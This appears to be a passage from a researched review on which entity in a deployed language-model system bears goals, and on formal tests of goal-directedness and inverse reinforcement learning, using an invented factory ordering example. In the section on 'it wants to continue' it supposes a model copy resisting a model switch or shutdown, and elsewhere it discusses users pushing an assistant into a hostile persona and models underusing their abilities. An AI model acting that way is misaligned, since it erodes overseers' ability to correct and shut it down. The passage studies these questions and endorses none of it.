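Jonathan Birch rejects the model, the virtual instance and the thread as candidates. He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and that the lasting partner users seem to meet is an illusion. His standard is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and intentions that link a person to an earlier self. In a chatbot, he says, only the written record and the similarity of the weights link one step to the next. He compares this with a doctor handing a patient over to a successor, who is still a different person however good the clinical notes are.

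Birch says the illusion is related to what happens when people watch the Heider-Simmel film and see simple moving shapes as characters with goals. He argues that only forward passes and physical machines could be conscious subjects. If he is right, nothing in a chat could be a conscious partner that lasts from one reply to the next.

Keeling and Street reply with another film. In *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If his brother joined him and the two separately predicted what Wilson would do next, treating it as a person, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them to be wrong. Two people who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check what it does, and the result corrects them both in the same way. Their psychological descriptions therefore have a real pattern to capture.

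Real patterns don't always have minds of their own. Keeling and Street consider two friends who play Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a rambling bard. The queen's wishes predict what her player will say, but the best account of the game involves only the two players, who want to have fun and know what their characters are like. That account also explains what happens when somebody breaks character. Keeling and Street think a chatbot has no coherent player behind its character, so the best account has to include the character. They locate the character in the conversation between the user and one or more models, and they think it can survive a change of model, much as the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* passes from one man to another.

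The argument depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument. It also fits a chat better than the factory, because they describe a user and a model that each form a picture of the other. An ordering agent that mostly reads price lists has no such partner.

### Beckmann and Butlin's reply from attention

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at what passes between forward passes. A language model has many attention heads, parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. The process works like this:

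1. When the network processes a token, each head computes two lists of numbers for it. The key indicates what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds the information.
2. The computer stores these lists in a memory called the KV cache.
3. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds in the values in proportion to how well their keys match.

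A later forward pass therefore reads some of the internal results of earlier ones, in addition to the words. Beckmann and Butlin call these links attention streams and count them for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. They give it 8 heads in each of 80 layers, so at token 101, with 100 tokens before it, the number of streams is:

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

Each stream carries a list of 128 numbers. Some of what the streams carry resembles an intention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the new line. Attention carried forward this feature, which influenced each word leading up to the rhyme.

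The number of streams is weak evidence by itself, since a weather simulation also passes huge quantities of numbers from one step to the next. What Beckmann and Butlin say about servers raises a more serious difficulty. When a conversation moves to another server, the operator usually doesn't send the cache along. The new server rebuilds it almost exactly by running the same model over the text so far. The text and the weights together are thus enough to recover everything in the streams, and Birch had already granted those two links. Beckmann and Butlin's claim that the streams are richer than the transcript could ever allow is true only of the transcript without the weights.

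Still, recovering a state from a record is different from having only the record. While a conversation stays on one server, the stored states influence what the model writes next. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on a model called Qwen 3 32B by altering the stored states behind its past replies while leaving the text alone. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the change and a "language model" in all ten after it. Since the text was the same, it can't explain the difference. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model, but it tests the disputed point directly, and the result goes against Birch's view.

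Birch also argues from mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the choice of sub-network affects only how the model processes each token locally. The attention layers are the same for every token, so the streams continue as before.

The reply succeeds for goals. If a server rebuilds the state that was steering a copy towards a low price, the copy will keep pursuing a low price, and its orders will be the same whether we call the result the same virtual instance or an exact successor. (Beckmann and Butlin leave both descriptions open.) The reply is a weaker answer to Birch about consciousness, where it might matter a great deal whether a state continued or a machine made another one like it.

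Beckmann and Butlin also use the cache to argue against Chalmers's thread view. Cached keys and values can be used only by the model that computed them, so a new model has to read the conversation from the beginning and compute its own. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit", and the first model's plan to write "rabbit" would be lost. They conclude that a conversation with two models contains two minds, one after the other.

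In the factory, what a goal belongs to depends on where it is kept. A goal written in a copy's instructions or on the notice board is part of the text, so a new model can read it and continue pursuing it. A plan that exists only in internal states may be lost when a new model takes over. We can therefore reasonably attribute goals stated in the text to the thread, and unstated goals to the virtual instance.

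### Personas

Attention doesn't ensure that a virtual instance keeps the same desires throughout a conversation. A user who writes the right sort of messages can push a helpful assistant into behaving like a villain, and no single set of desires fits its behavior both before and after the change. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates based on personas. They use "persona" to mean a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that can recur in other conversations, and they cite experiments in which a few patterns of internal activity appear to control such profiles.

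On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so when the assistant turns into the villain, one mind replaces another. The main argument for this view is based on coherence. The philosopher Christopher Register, who works on which AI systems could matter morally, holds that an entity's desires must be at least minimally coherent for it to have coherent interests, and that without such interests nothing could benefit or harm it. Personas meet this requirement more easily than whole conversations do.

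A similar case is that of Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say that one man lived through the change. Supporters of the instance-persona view can reply that Gage kept his body, whereas a language model has no body to make it the same individual after a change. Memory is harder for them to explain, because the villain can draw on everything in the cache, including beliefs and intentions that formed while the assistant was active. On their view, the new mind would begin its existence with another mind's memories.

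On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona, wherever it appears. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for a kind of chatbot character that people write to him about, convinced that they have brought out a conscious being. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses the account, and later gets the same model to produce the same character again. It would be natural to say that the user had, to some extent, got Aura back.

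The main objection is that no memories or intentions pass between the two conversations. If one instance of a persona learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt while another learns that it is expanding, a single mind seems to believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person whose beliefs change with experience. The comparison helps only a little, because the two instances can act on their contradictory beliefs at the same time. It seems better to ascribe only standing values to the persona across conversations, and to look within each conversation for the beliefs and particular goals that accompany those values.

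Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, gives a reason to doubt that a persona is a bearer. Experienced listeners can recognise an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour, and another guitarist can imitate his style, but nobody thinks the style is an individual. In the same way, several bearers could share one character, and a bearer's character could change. Beckmann and Butlin accept that personas might be more like personalities than like minds, though they don't think the evidence forces this conclusion. Their model-persona view also needs personas to have fairly sharp boundaries, because if one shaded gradually into the next, nobody could say when the same persona had come back.

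They distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. A helpful assistant can play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and still refuse a harmful request. The factory's thrifty buyer is probably such a role, which the ordinary assistant persona plays because the instructions call for it.

### Counting the bearers in the ordering system

In this invented example, each of the 300 copies handles one conversation on a Friday. The company that rents out the model runs these conversations on 12 servers, alongside other customers' work. Sixty conversations switch once from the standard model to a larger one because their orders are complicated. In ten of the other 240, a long quarrel with a supplier's chatbot shifts the standard model from its assistant persona into a hostile one. Each conversation produces 2,000 tokens.

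| Bearer | Number that Friday | What would end one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | Someone deletes every copy of its weights |
| Physical machine | 12 | The server breaks down for good |
| Virtual instance | 240 + (60 × 2) = 360 | The conversation closes or switches models |
| Thread | 300 | The conversation closes |
| Forward pass | 300 × 2,000 = 600,000 | The token appears |
| Persona in one instance | 360 + 10 = 370 | The conversation closes, switches models or changes persona |
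| Persona across instances | 3 | Retraining removes the persona from that model |

The three personas in the last row are the assistant in the standard model, the assistant in the larger model, and the hostile persona in the standard model. The count of forward passes excludes those in which the network only reads.

The "it" in "It wants lower prices" doesn't refer to a single thing under any of these views. If Friday had involved only one model and no quarrels, there would be one "it" whether the staff counted models or personas across instances. But the same assistant might also be ordering for a hospital, with instructions to pay whatever gets supplies there fastest, so low prices couldn't be its general goal. At most, it would have a standing preference for following its instructions. The staff could also use "it" to mean all 300 copies and their notice board as one group, but they would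 then need evidence that the copies act together.

### What "it wants to continue" would mean

Suppose a copy writes on the notice board that it wants to continue. This would be weak evidence of a desire, but if the sentence were true, its meaning would depend on what "it" refers to. A virtual instance that wanted to continue would have a reason to resist a switch to the larger model. A thread could accept the switch and would have a reason to resist only the end of the conversation. A persona that exists across instances would lose nothing from either, but retraining could end it. The wish would make no sense for a forward pass, because a different forward pass produces each word of the sentence.

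What a goal belongs to may survive a pause in computation. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a chatbot lies dormant after each reply, with no computation until the user writes again. The same holds for an agent whenever its software isn't calling the model. Shanahan suggests that the "I" in a chatbot's reply might refer to the model together with the saved state of one conversation. On that reading, what the goal belongs to would still be intact after a year's pause.

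Russell's coffee-fetching machine had to stay on because nothing else would fetch the coffee. In the factory, any copy that reads the notice board could finish another's orders, so the goal of low prices gives no copy a special reason to keep itself running. People may still expect a copy to resist being shut down, because a person in its place would be facing death.

What the model reads about itself may also matter. In 2026, Douglas and colleagues investigated whether language models could adopt six different boundaries for the self, and whether doing so affected their behaviour. Loi lists the six as the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system together with its surrounding software. Loi points out that a model's adopting a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is the true one. But knowing which boundary a model has adopted could still help predict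 its behaviour. For example, a copy that treats the whole collective as "I" might let its own conversation close and work to protect the other copies.

### Choosing by purpose

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compared AI systems with Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah. Pando looks like a forest of some 47,000 trees, but the trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so biologists count it as a single organism, though a logger would reasonably count trunks. The comparison helps break the habit of expecting one body per individual. But it can mislead about what connects the parts, because Pando's roots can carry water from one trunk to another, while shared weights carry nothing from one conversation to another. The weights are more like the trunks' shared genes, and the factory's nearest equivalent to the roots is the notice board.

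Several philosophers have likewise concluded that the count depends on the context. A workable rule for goals is to start with what someone wants to predict or decide, then list the changes that could happen in the meantime, such as a new server, model, conversation or persona. One then chooses the smallest bearer that would last through those changes and whose behaviour the goal would predict throughout. Forward passes don't qualify because they end too soon. Choosing the smallest bearer keeps the staff from making claims about other customers' conversations, which they have never seen.

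To predict what one copy will order this afternoon, the staff should choose the thread, because the conversation may change servers and models before evening. To predict whether copies will still be thrifty in next week's conversations, they need the persona across instances, together with the instructions that make it a buyer. If the factory is also about to change models, that persona won't last, and the best candidate is the whole ordering system, including its instructions and notice board. An engineer trying to stop a copy from placing bad orders also needs to identify the thread, because switching off one server may only move the conversation to another.

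The rule doesn't extend to suffering. Closing the factory's account might harm 300 beings, three, or none, and the number can't depend on what anyone wanted to find out. Register's test of coherent interests can narrow the candidates. Birch would add that the entity must be capable of consciousness, which we can't establish from any of the counts in the table.

Sometimes no candidate will pass. A copy might delay an order for bolts to save money one Friday and pay extra for the same bolts the next, even though the prices and instructions haven't changed. The staff would then do better to drop the claim that something wants lower prices and just record which orders were late.

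## Measuring from behaviour whether a system pursues a goal

Once the staff have decided which conversation or system might have the goal, they need to show that a goal explains its orders better than a simple rule does. The rule "hold orders back on Fridays", for example, would produce many of the same delays as a desire for low prices. They could start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal when doing so helps to predict behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have turned versions of this view into formal tests.

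These tests do not refer to bodies or feelings, so an investigator can apply them to a mouse or a chatbot. They all use the idea of a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to describe the same behaviour. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. In an agent description, the system has a goal and does whatever best serves it, apart from occasional mistakes.

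Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas someone who described the stone as wanting to reach the ground would still have to explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picked moves for AlphaGo is much better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than a full list of its weights.

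The test has four steps:

1. Write down a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals.
2. Work out how probable each of them makes the actions that the system took.
3. Average these probabilities within each set, giving more weight to any description that seemed likelier at the start.
4. Start from even odds between agent and device, and update them with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

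Suppose that the agent descriptions give each of a copy's last ten decisions a probability of 0.8, and the device descriptions give each a probability of 0.6. The probability of all ten decisions is then 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 under the agent descriptions and 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 under the device descriptions. The probability that the copy is an agent is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.006), or about 95%, even though the agent descriptions have only a modest advantage on each decision.

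Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Their agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent description by over 900 to one. The odds also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent.

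On one route, the triangle followed the walls. The test favoured describing it as a device that turns whenever it meets a wall, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them. On another route, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test favoured the agent description of that route only when the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

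The triangle also moved at random for 100 steps, and the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The test divides all the probability between the two descriptions, so one can receive a high probability even though neither predicted the random moves well. The result also depends on which goals and devices the investigator thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

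### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this test considers only what a system has actually done. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as if it had been trying to. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would do nothing different if the pipe were wider, but a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

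Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. An investigator can lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, or leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. After either change, choosing left gives a 0.70 chance of cheese. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will keep going right.

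The mouse must be able to learn about the change. If the investigator alters the ice once, in secret, and the mouse still goes right, its choice doesn't show anything about its goals. The investigator can repeat the new conditions until the mouse has had time to learn about them or, if the subjects are people, tell them. Given enough experiments of this kind, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms can identify which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

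Under this definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a trained reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

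Language models are harder to classify. The weights of the factory's copies don't change, but a copy that reads a notice about a fixed-price contract may stop delaying its orders within the same conversation. The copy passes the test if the notice counts as telling it about a change, as one would tell a person. If the notice counts as just another input to a policy that never changes, only the training process could pass. The first description is more useful for predicting orders, because it describes how the copy responds to news.

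### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out a similar problem with how the modeller describes the situation. The same mouse and cheese can appear in a causal model with or without separate variables for the rules of the environment, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues also want a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is higher the better a supposed goal predicts a system's decisions:

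MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the supposed utility function, for example one that gives a higher number to a lower price.
- π is the system's actual policy.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all the decisions under study.
- Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes the decision.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so 1/|dom(D)| is the probability that pure chance gives to each.
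- q is a model of how something that pursues U with a certain degree of success would behave, and q(D | Pa_D) is the probability that this model gives to the option the system took. For each level of expected utility that is possible, the investigator uses the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does on U. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.)
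- max_q means that the investigator tries all these models and keeps the one that predicts best.
- E_π is the average over the situations and actions that the system's own policy produces.
- log is the natural logarithm, which gives the score in units called nats.

Suppose one of the factory's copies reads a reliable price forecast every Friday, and prices rise as often as they fall. It is cheaper to order now if prices are about to rise and to wait if they are about to fall. To test whether the copy pursues low prices, let U be +1 for the cheaper option and −1 for the more expensive one. The copy takes the cheaper option 90% of the time.

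1. Pure chance gives each of the two options a probability of 1/2, and log(1/2) = −0.693.
2. With a single decision, each model q takes the cheaper option with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β stands for how strongly the model pursues the goal. At β = 0 the model tosses a coin, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the cheaper option.
3. The model that best predicts this copy takes the cheaper option with probability 0.9, which requires β = log 3 ≈ 1.10.
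4. The average log probability under that model is (0.9 × log 0.9) + (0.1 × log 0.1) = −0.325.
5. The score is −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368, or about 0.37 nats.

The same method gives 0.19 for a probability of 0.8, which matches the example that MacDermott and colleagues work through for a mouse.

| How often the copy takes the cheaper option | Score per Friday | What the staff may conclude |
|---|---|---|
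| 50% | 0 nats | Supposing a goal of low prices predicts these orders no better than a coin toss |
| 90% | 0.37 nats | The goal helps to predict the orders; ten such Fridays favour it over a coin toss by about 40 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.69 nats | This is the highest score possible with two options; ten such Fridays favour the goal by about 1,000 to 1 |

The odds in the table compare the goal with chance, but a habit can also do better than chance. Suppose a copy holds back every Friday without reading the forecast. If prices rise as often as they fall, it takes the cheaper option half the time and scores 0. If prices fall every week, the same habit always gives the cheaper option and scores 0.69. So the staff shouldn't conclude much from a high score during a long fall in prices. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and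 suggest that combining it with changes like those of Kenton and colleagues might help solve this problem.

A copy that took the more expensive option every time would also score 0.69. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's results on U are an accident, and always choosing the more expensive option is as unlikely to happen by accident as always choosing the cheaper one. An investigator can fix this by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

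Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions. Scores also depend on how easy the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when the goal was to reach any of four squares. Many policies can reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

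When the researchers searched a large class of utility functions for the one that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36 in all versions of the task. With the larger goal, the policy always headed for the nearest squares, so it seemed to be pursuing only those squares. A high score for one goal therefore doesn't rule out another goal that fits the behaviour as well or better. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about goals that lead to other goals, which implies that if the copies' orders affect the factory's profit only through its purchasing bill, the copies must score at least as high for some goal concerning the bill as for any goal concerning profit. We can't tell from the score which of these the copies pursue for its own sake.

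The investigator also has to choose which outcomes to measure. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because we can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. At the factory, the staff should measure the prices paid. For a long series of decisions, they would also need a simulated market to try out other policies, because they can't compute the score from a record of past orders alone.

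These tests can disagree. A copy that follows the forecast perfectly gets the highest MEG score, but it resembles a thermostat on the agent-or-device test, because "hold back if the forecast is down" is about as simple as "get a low price". If the factory then changes suppliers, delivery charges and contract terms, and the copy keeps finding the cheaper option, a rule describing its behaviour needs a new clause for every change, while the same goal still describes it. Both tests are therefore more informative when conditions vary.

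### Willingness and ability

A system can do badly at a task because it isn't able to do better, or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. The tests described so far don't separate these explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

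GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model is able to build one of 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A weak model gets a score of 1 if it does its best, which is higher than the score of a strong model that makes little effort.

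The experiments took place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. The researchers worked out the score in three steps:

1. They gave the model the separate task of finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors.
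2. They simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This gave the result to expect from full use of the model's abilities.
3. They gave the model the whole task and compared its towers with the simulated ones.

In other tasks the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. Sometimes it only had to state the arrangement, and sometimes it had to build the towers while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and ran each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

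Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that involved measuring. The shortfall was too small for the researchers to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

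The scores measured how fully each model used its abilities, rather than how often it succeeded. No model built the two towers perfectly when it knew the heights in advance, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but they were no better than the others at the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that willingness to use an ability is a fairly stable trait, at least in block-building tasks.

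To test whether the shortfall arose because models get worse as the text in front of them grows, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate parts of the task in one continuous conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they were given the whole task at once. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when told to "really go for it" and got worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

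Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that measures each block once could be careless about towers, or it could be pursuing brevity well. At the factory, a copy might check five suppliers when asked only for the cheapest price, but just one when it places a whole order. It would then be able to find low prices but not be fully using that ability when it orders. This would count against the staff's claim that the copy wants lower prices, but it wouldn't show that the copy has no goals.

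These figures describe models from early 2025 and may not hold for current ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a later test that also checked a language model agent's abilities first. The researchers then altered the agent's surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. Its behaviour was robust to changes that didn't make the task harder, and to having to reach one goal on the way to another. Harder tasks affected it, and so did irrelevant features that looked like goals. This last weakness would matter in practice, because a copy could pursue an advertised discount that doesn't lower the final bill.

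### Missing cheese, and what counts as cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Better experiments can answer some of its objections.

In a grid without cheese, no route is better than another, so a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves just like one that is wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, which seems right. But Rajcic and Søgaard correctly object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so it shows only that all behaviours are tied. At the factory, a fixed-price contract would reduce every copy's score for low prices to 0, including that of a copy that would go back to looking for bargains when the contract ended.

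The missing cheese is a fault in the experiment, which the investigator can fix by putting it back. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that such problems are easy to address, and suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could help because it accounts for what the agent can achieve. In a grid without cheese, full effort and random movement give the same result, so the method would divide zero by zero. The investigator would then know that this grid can't test for the goal.

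Rajcic and Søgaard's next objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to its hunger. An experiment can separate two of these goals if they would lead to different actions, for example by offering a different cheese. But someone can always add another detail to the description, so no series of experiments will exclude every version. The investigator can reasonably stop when the remaining versions would lead to the same actions in every situation that matters. If the factory has only one supplier and will never have another, the staff don't need to find out whether a copy wants low prices in general or low prices from that supplier.

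Some of these uncertainties are about what words mean. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse whose goal is to obtain cheese would succeed if someone granted it the legal rights to the cheese. We can't learn what "obtain" means by experimenting on the mouse, so the investigator has to decide before starting which outcomes count as success.

### Agents that influence one another

The objection from mutual influence is more serious for distributed systems. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and see what the other does. If they compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow this kind of circular dependence. Methods from game theory allow it, but they need further assumptions,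 such as what each mouse knows about the other, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The factory's copies influence one another through the notice board. An investigator can remove this feedback by giving one copy a board with notes written in advance, then changing the notes and measuring how its orders change. With the notes fixed, the other copies are part of the environment, and the single-agent tests apply again. This gives a fair score for one copy under those conditions, but it doesn't measure what happens when all 300 react to one another, because the experiment removes that interaction.

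Rajcic and Søgaard recommend realistic simulations of many agents, in which researchers watch how patterns of behaviour develop without assuming that any agent has a particular goal. This would be useful at the factory, where the staff could run all the copies against a simulated supplier. The main drawback, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, is that people will find new uses for these systems, and a simulation of today's uses may be a poor guide to them.

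Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would show whether it has a goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no single recognisable form inside a network, though they admit that the programs may have been at fault. The experiment also used only the networks' weights, whereas researchers can examine a network's activity while it works, as the 2026 evaluation did. It is therefore weak evidence that goals cannot be detected inside a language model.

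### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) claims more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. It starts from a common account in which an agent has four properties, and argues that an observer must make a choice before deciding whether a system has any of them.

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. At the factory, the notice board could belong to a copy or to its environment.
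- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a system passes depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their own method.
- An agent has a goal. We can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could want 20 degrees, and a rock could want to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals.
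- An agent adapts. A policy that gives a different action for each input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the policy itself.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work, but the examples are convincing. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat is another good example, because it counts as an agent when the observer includes its designers in the analysis.

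A measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, as speed does, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 200 km/h, the passenger is moving at 205 km/h relative to the ground, and two people who agree on the frame must agree on the number. Similarly, once two investigators have agreed on the system, its options, the utility function and the range of situations, either of them can check the calculation of the MEG score.

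The dispute therefore depends on whether some frames are better than others. Calling the choice "arbitrary" seems too strong. Abel and colleagues themselves observe that Dennett's view could provide a principle for choosing frames, based on how well they predict or explain. Supposing that a rock wants to be a rock doesn't help anyone predict where it will roll, which is a good reason to reject that frame. Other frames can be compared by experiment in the same way. The staff could treat a single copy as the system, then a copy together with its notice board, and see which choice better predicts next month's orders.

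Which system to examine depends on what someone wants to predict, and experiments can't decide what they should want to predict. A purchasing manager who wants to predict next week's orders has reason to look at one copy of the model, whose weights stay the same. An engineer who wants to predict what the next version will do has reason to include the training process, which may pass Kenton and colleagues' test even if the copy fails it. The manager and the engineer can give different answers about whether there is an agent while agreeing on the facts.

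Anyone who reports a score should therefore report its frame too. For example, the staff might write that one copy, together with its notice board, scored 0.37 nats per Friday for low prices, measured over 20 Fridays on which prices rose as often as they fell. Someone who preferred another frame could still check that claim.

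## Working out which goal, when many fit the same behaviour

A copy that scores well for low prices might still be pursuing something else, such as keeping to a weekly spending limit or winning the approval of whoever reads the invoices. To work out which goal it has, an investigator has to reason backwards from what it does.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which is a utility function that scores each step a system takes, and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A typical version has four steps:

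1. List the situations the system can be in, the actions open to it, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.
2. Propose a reward function.
3. Work out what a system with that reward function would do.
4. Compare this with what the system did, adjust the reward function, and repeat until the two match as closely as possible.

Economists independently developed very similar methods, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples shows why inferring a goal is useful even when there is a record of past behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has changed the tax so little that economists couldn't tell from past sales what a cut would do. They therefore estimated what car owners wanted, and used that to calculate what these owners would buy under other taxes.

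Step 3 needs an assumption about mistakes, because real choices are rarely perfect. A common one, which the MEG score also uses, is that better actions are more likely, but not certain:

P(action) = e^(value of action / σ) / Σ e^(value of each available action / σ)

A larger σ, like a smaller β in that score, makes the choices more erratic. Economists usually attribute the apparent randomness to things the buyer knows and the observer doesn't. One copy can buy a box of bolts for €200 on Friday or wait until Monday, when the expected price is €189. If σ is 10, the copy waits with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), or about 75%. A copy that cared twice as much about every euro but had a σ of 20 would also wait about 75% of the time, so an observer can't tell from the orders alone a careful buyer from a more careless one who cares more about money.

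### Why more than one reward function fits

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three reasons why behaviour doesn't single out one reward function.

- A constant reward function, which gives every outcome the same number, makes every policy equally good. It fits whatever the system does and so predicts nothing, and no experiment can rule it out.
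- Changing the units makes no difference. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- The investigator may have seen too few environments. If the cheapest supplier is also the nearest, a copy that always buys there might want low prices or short journeys.

Real doubt about a system's goal comes only from observing it in too few environments. An investigator can reasonably set aside the constant function, which values every outcome equally, because it fits any behaviour and so doesn't help predict what the system will do.

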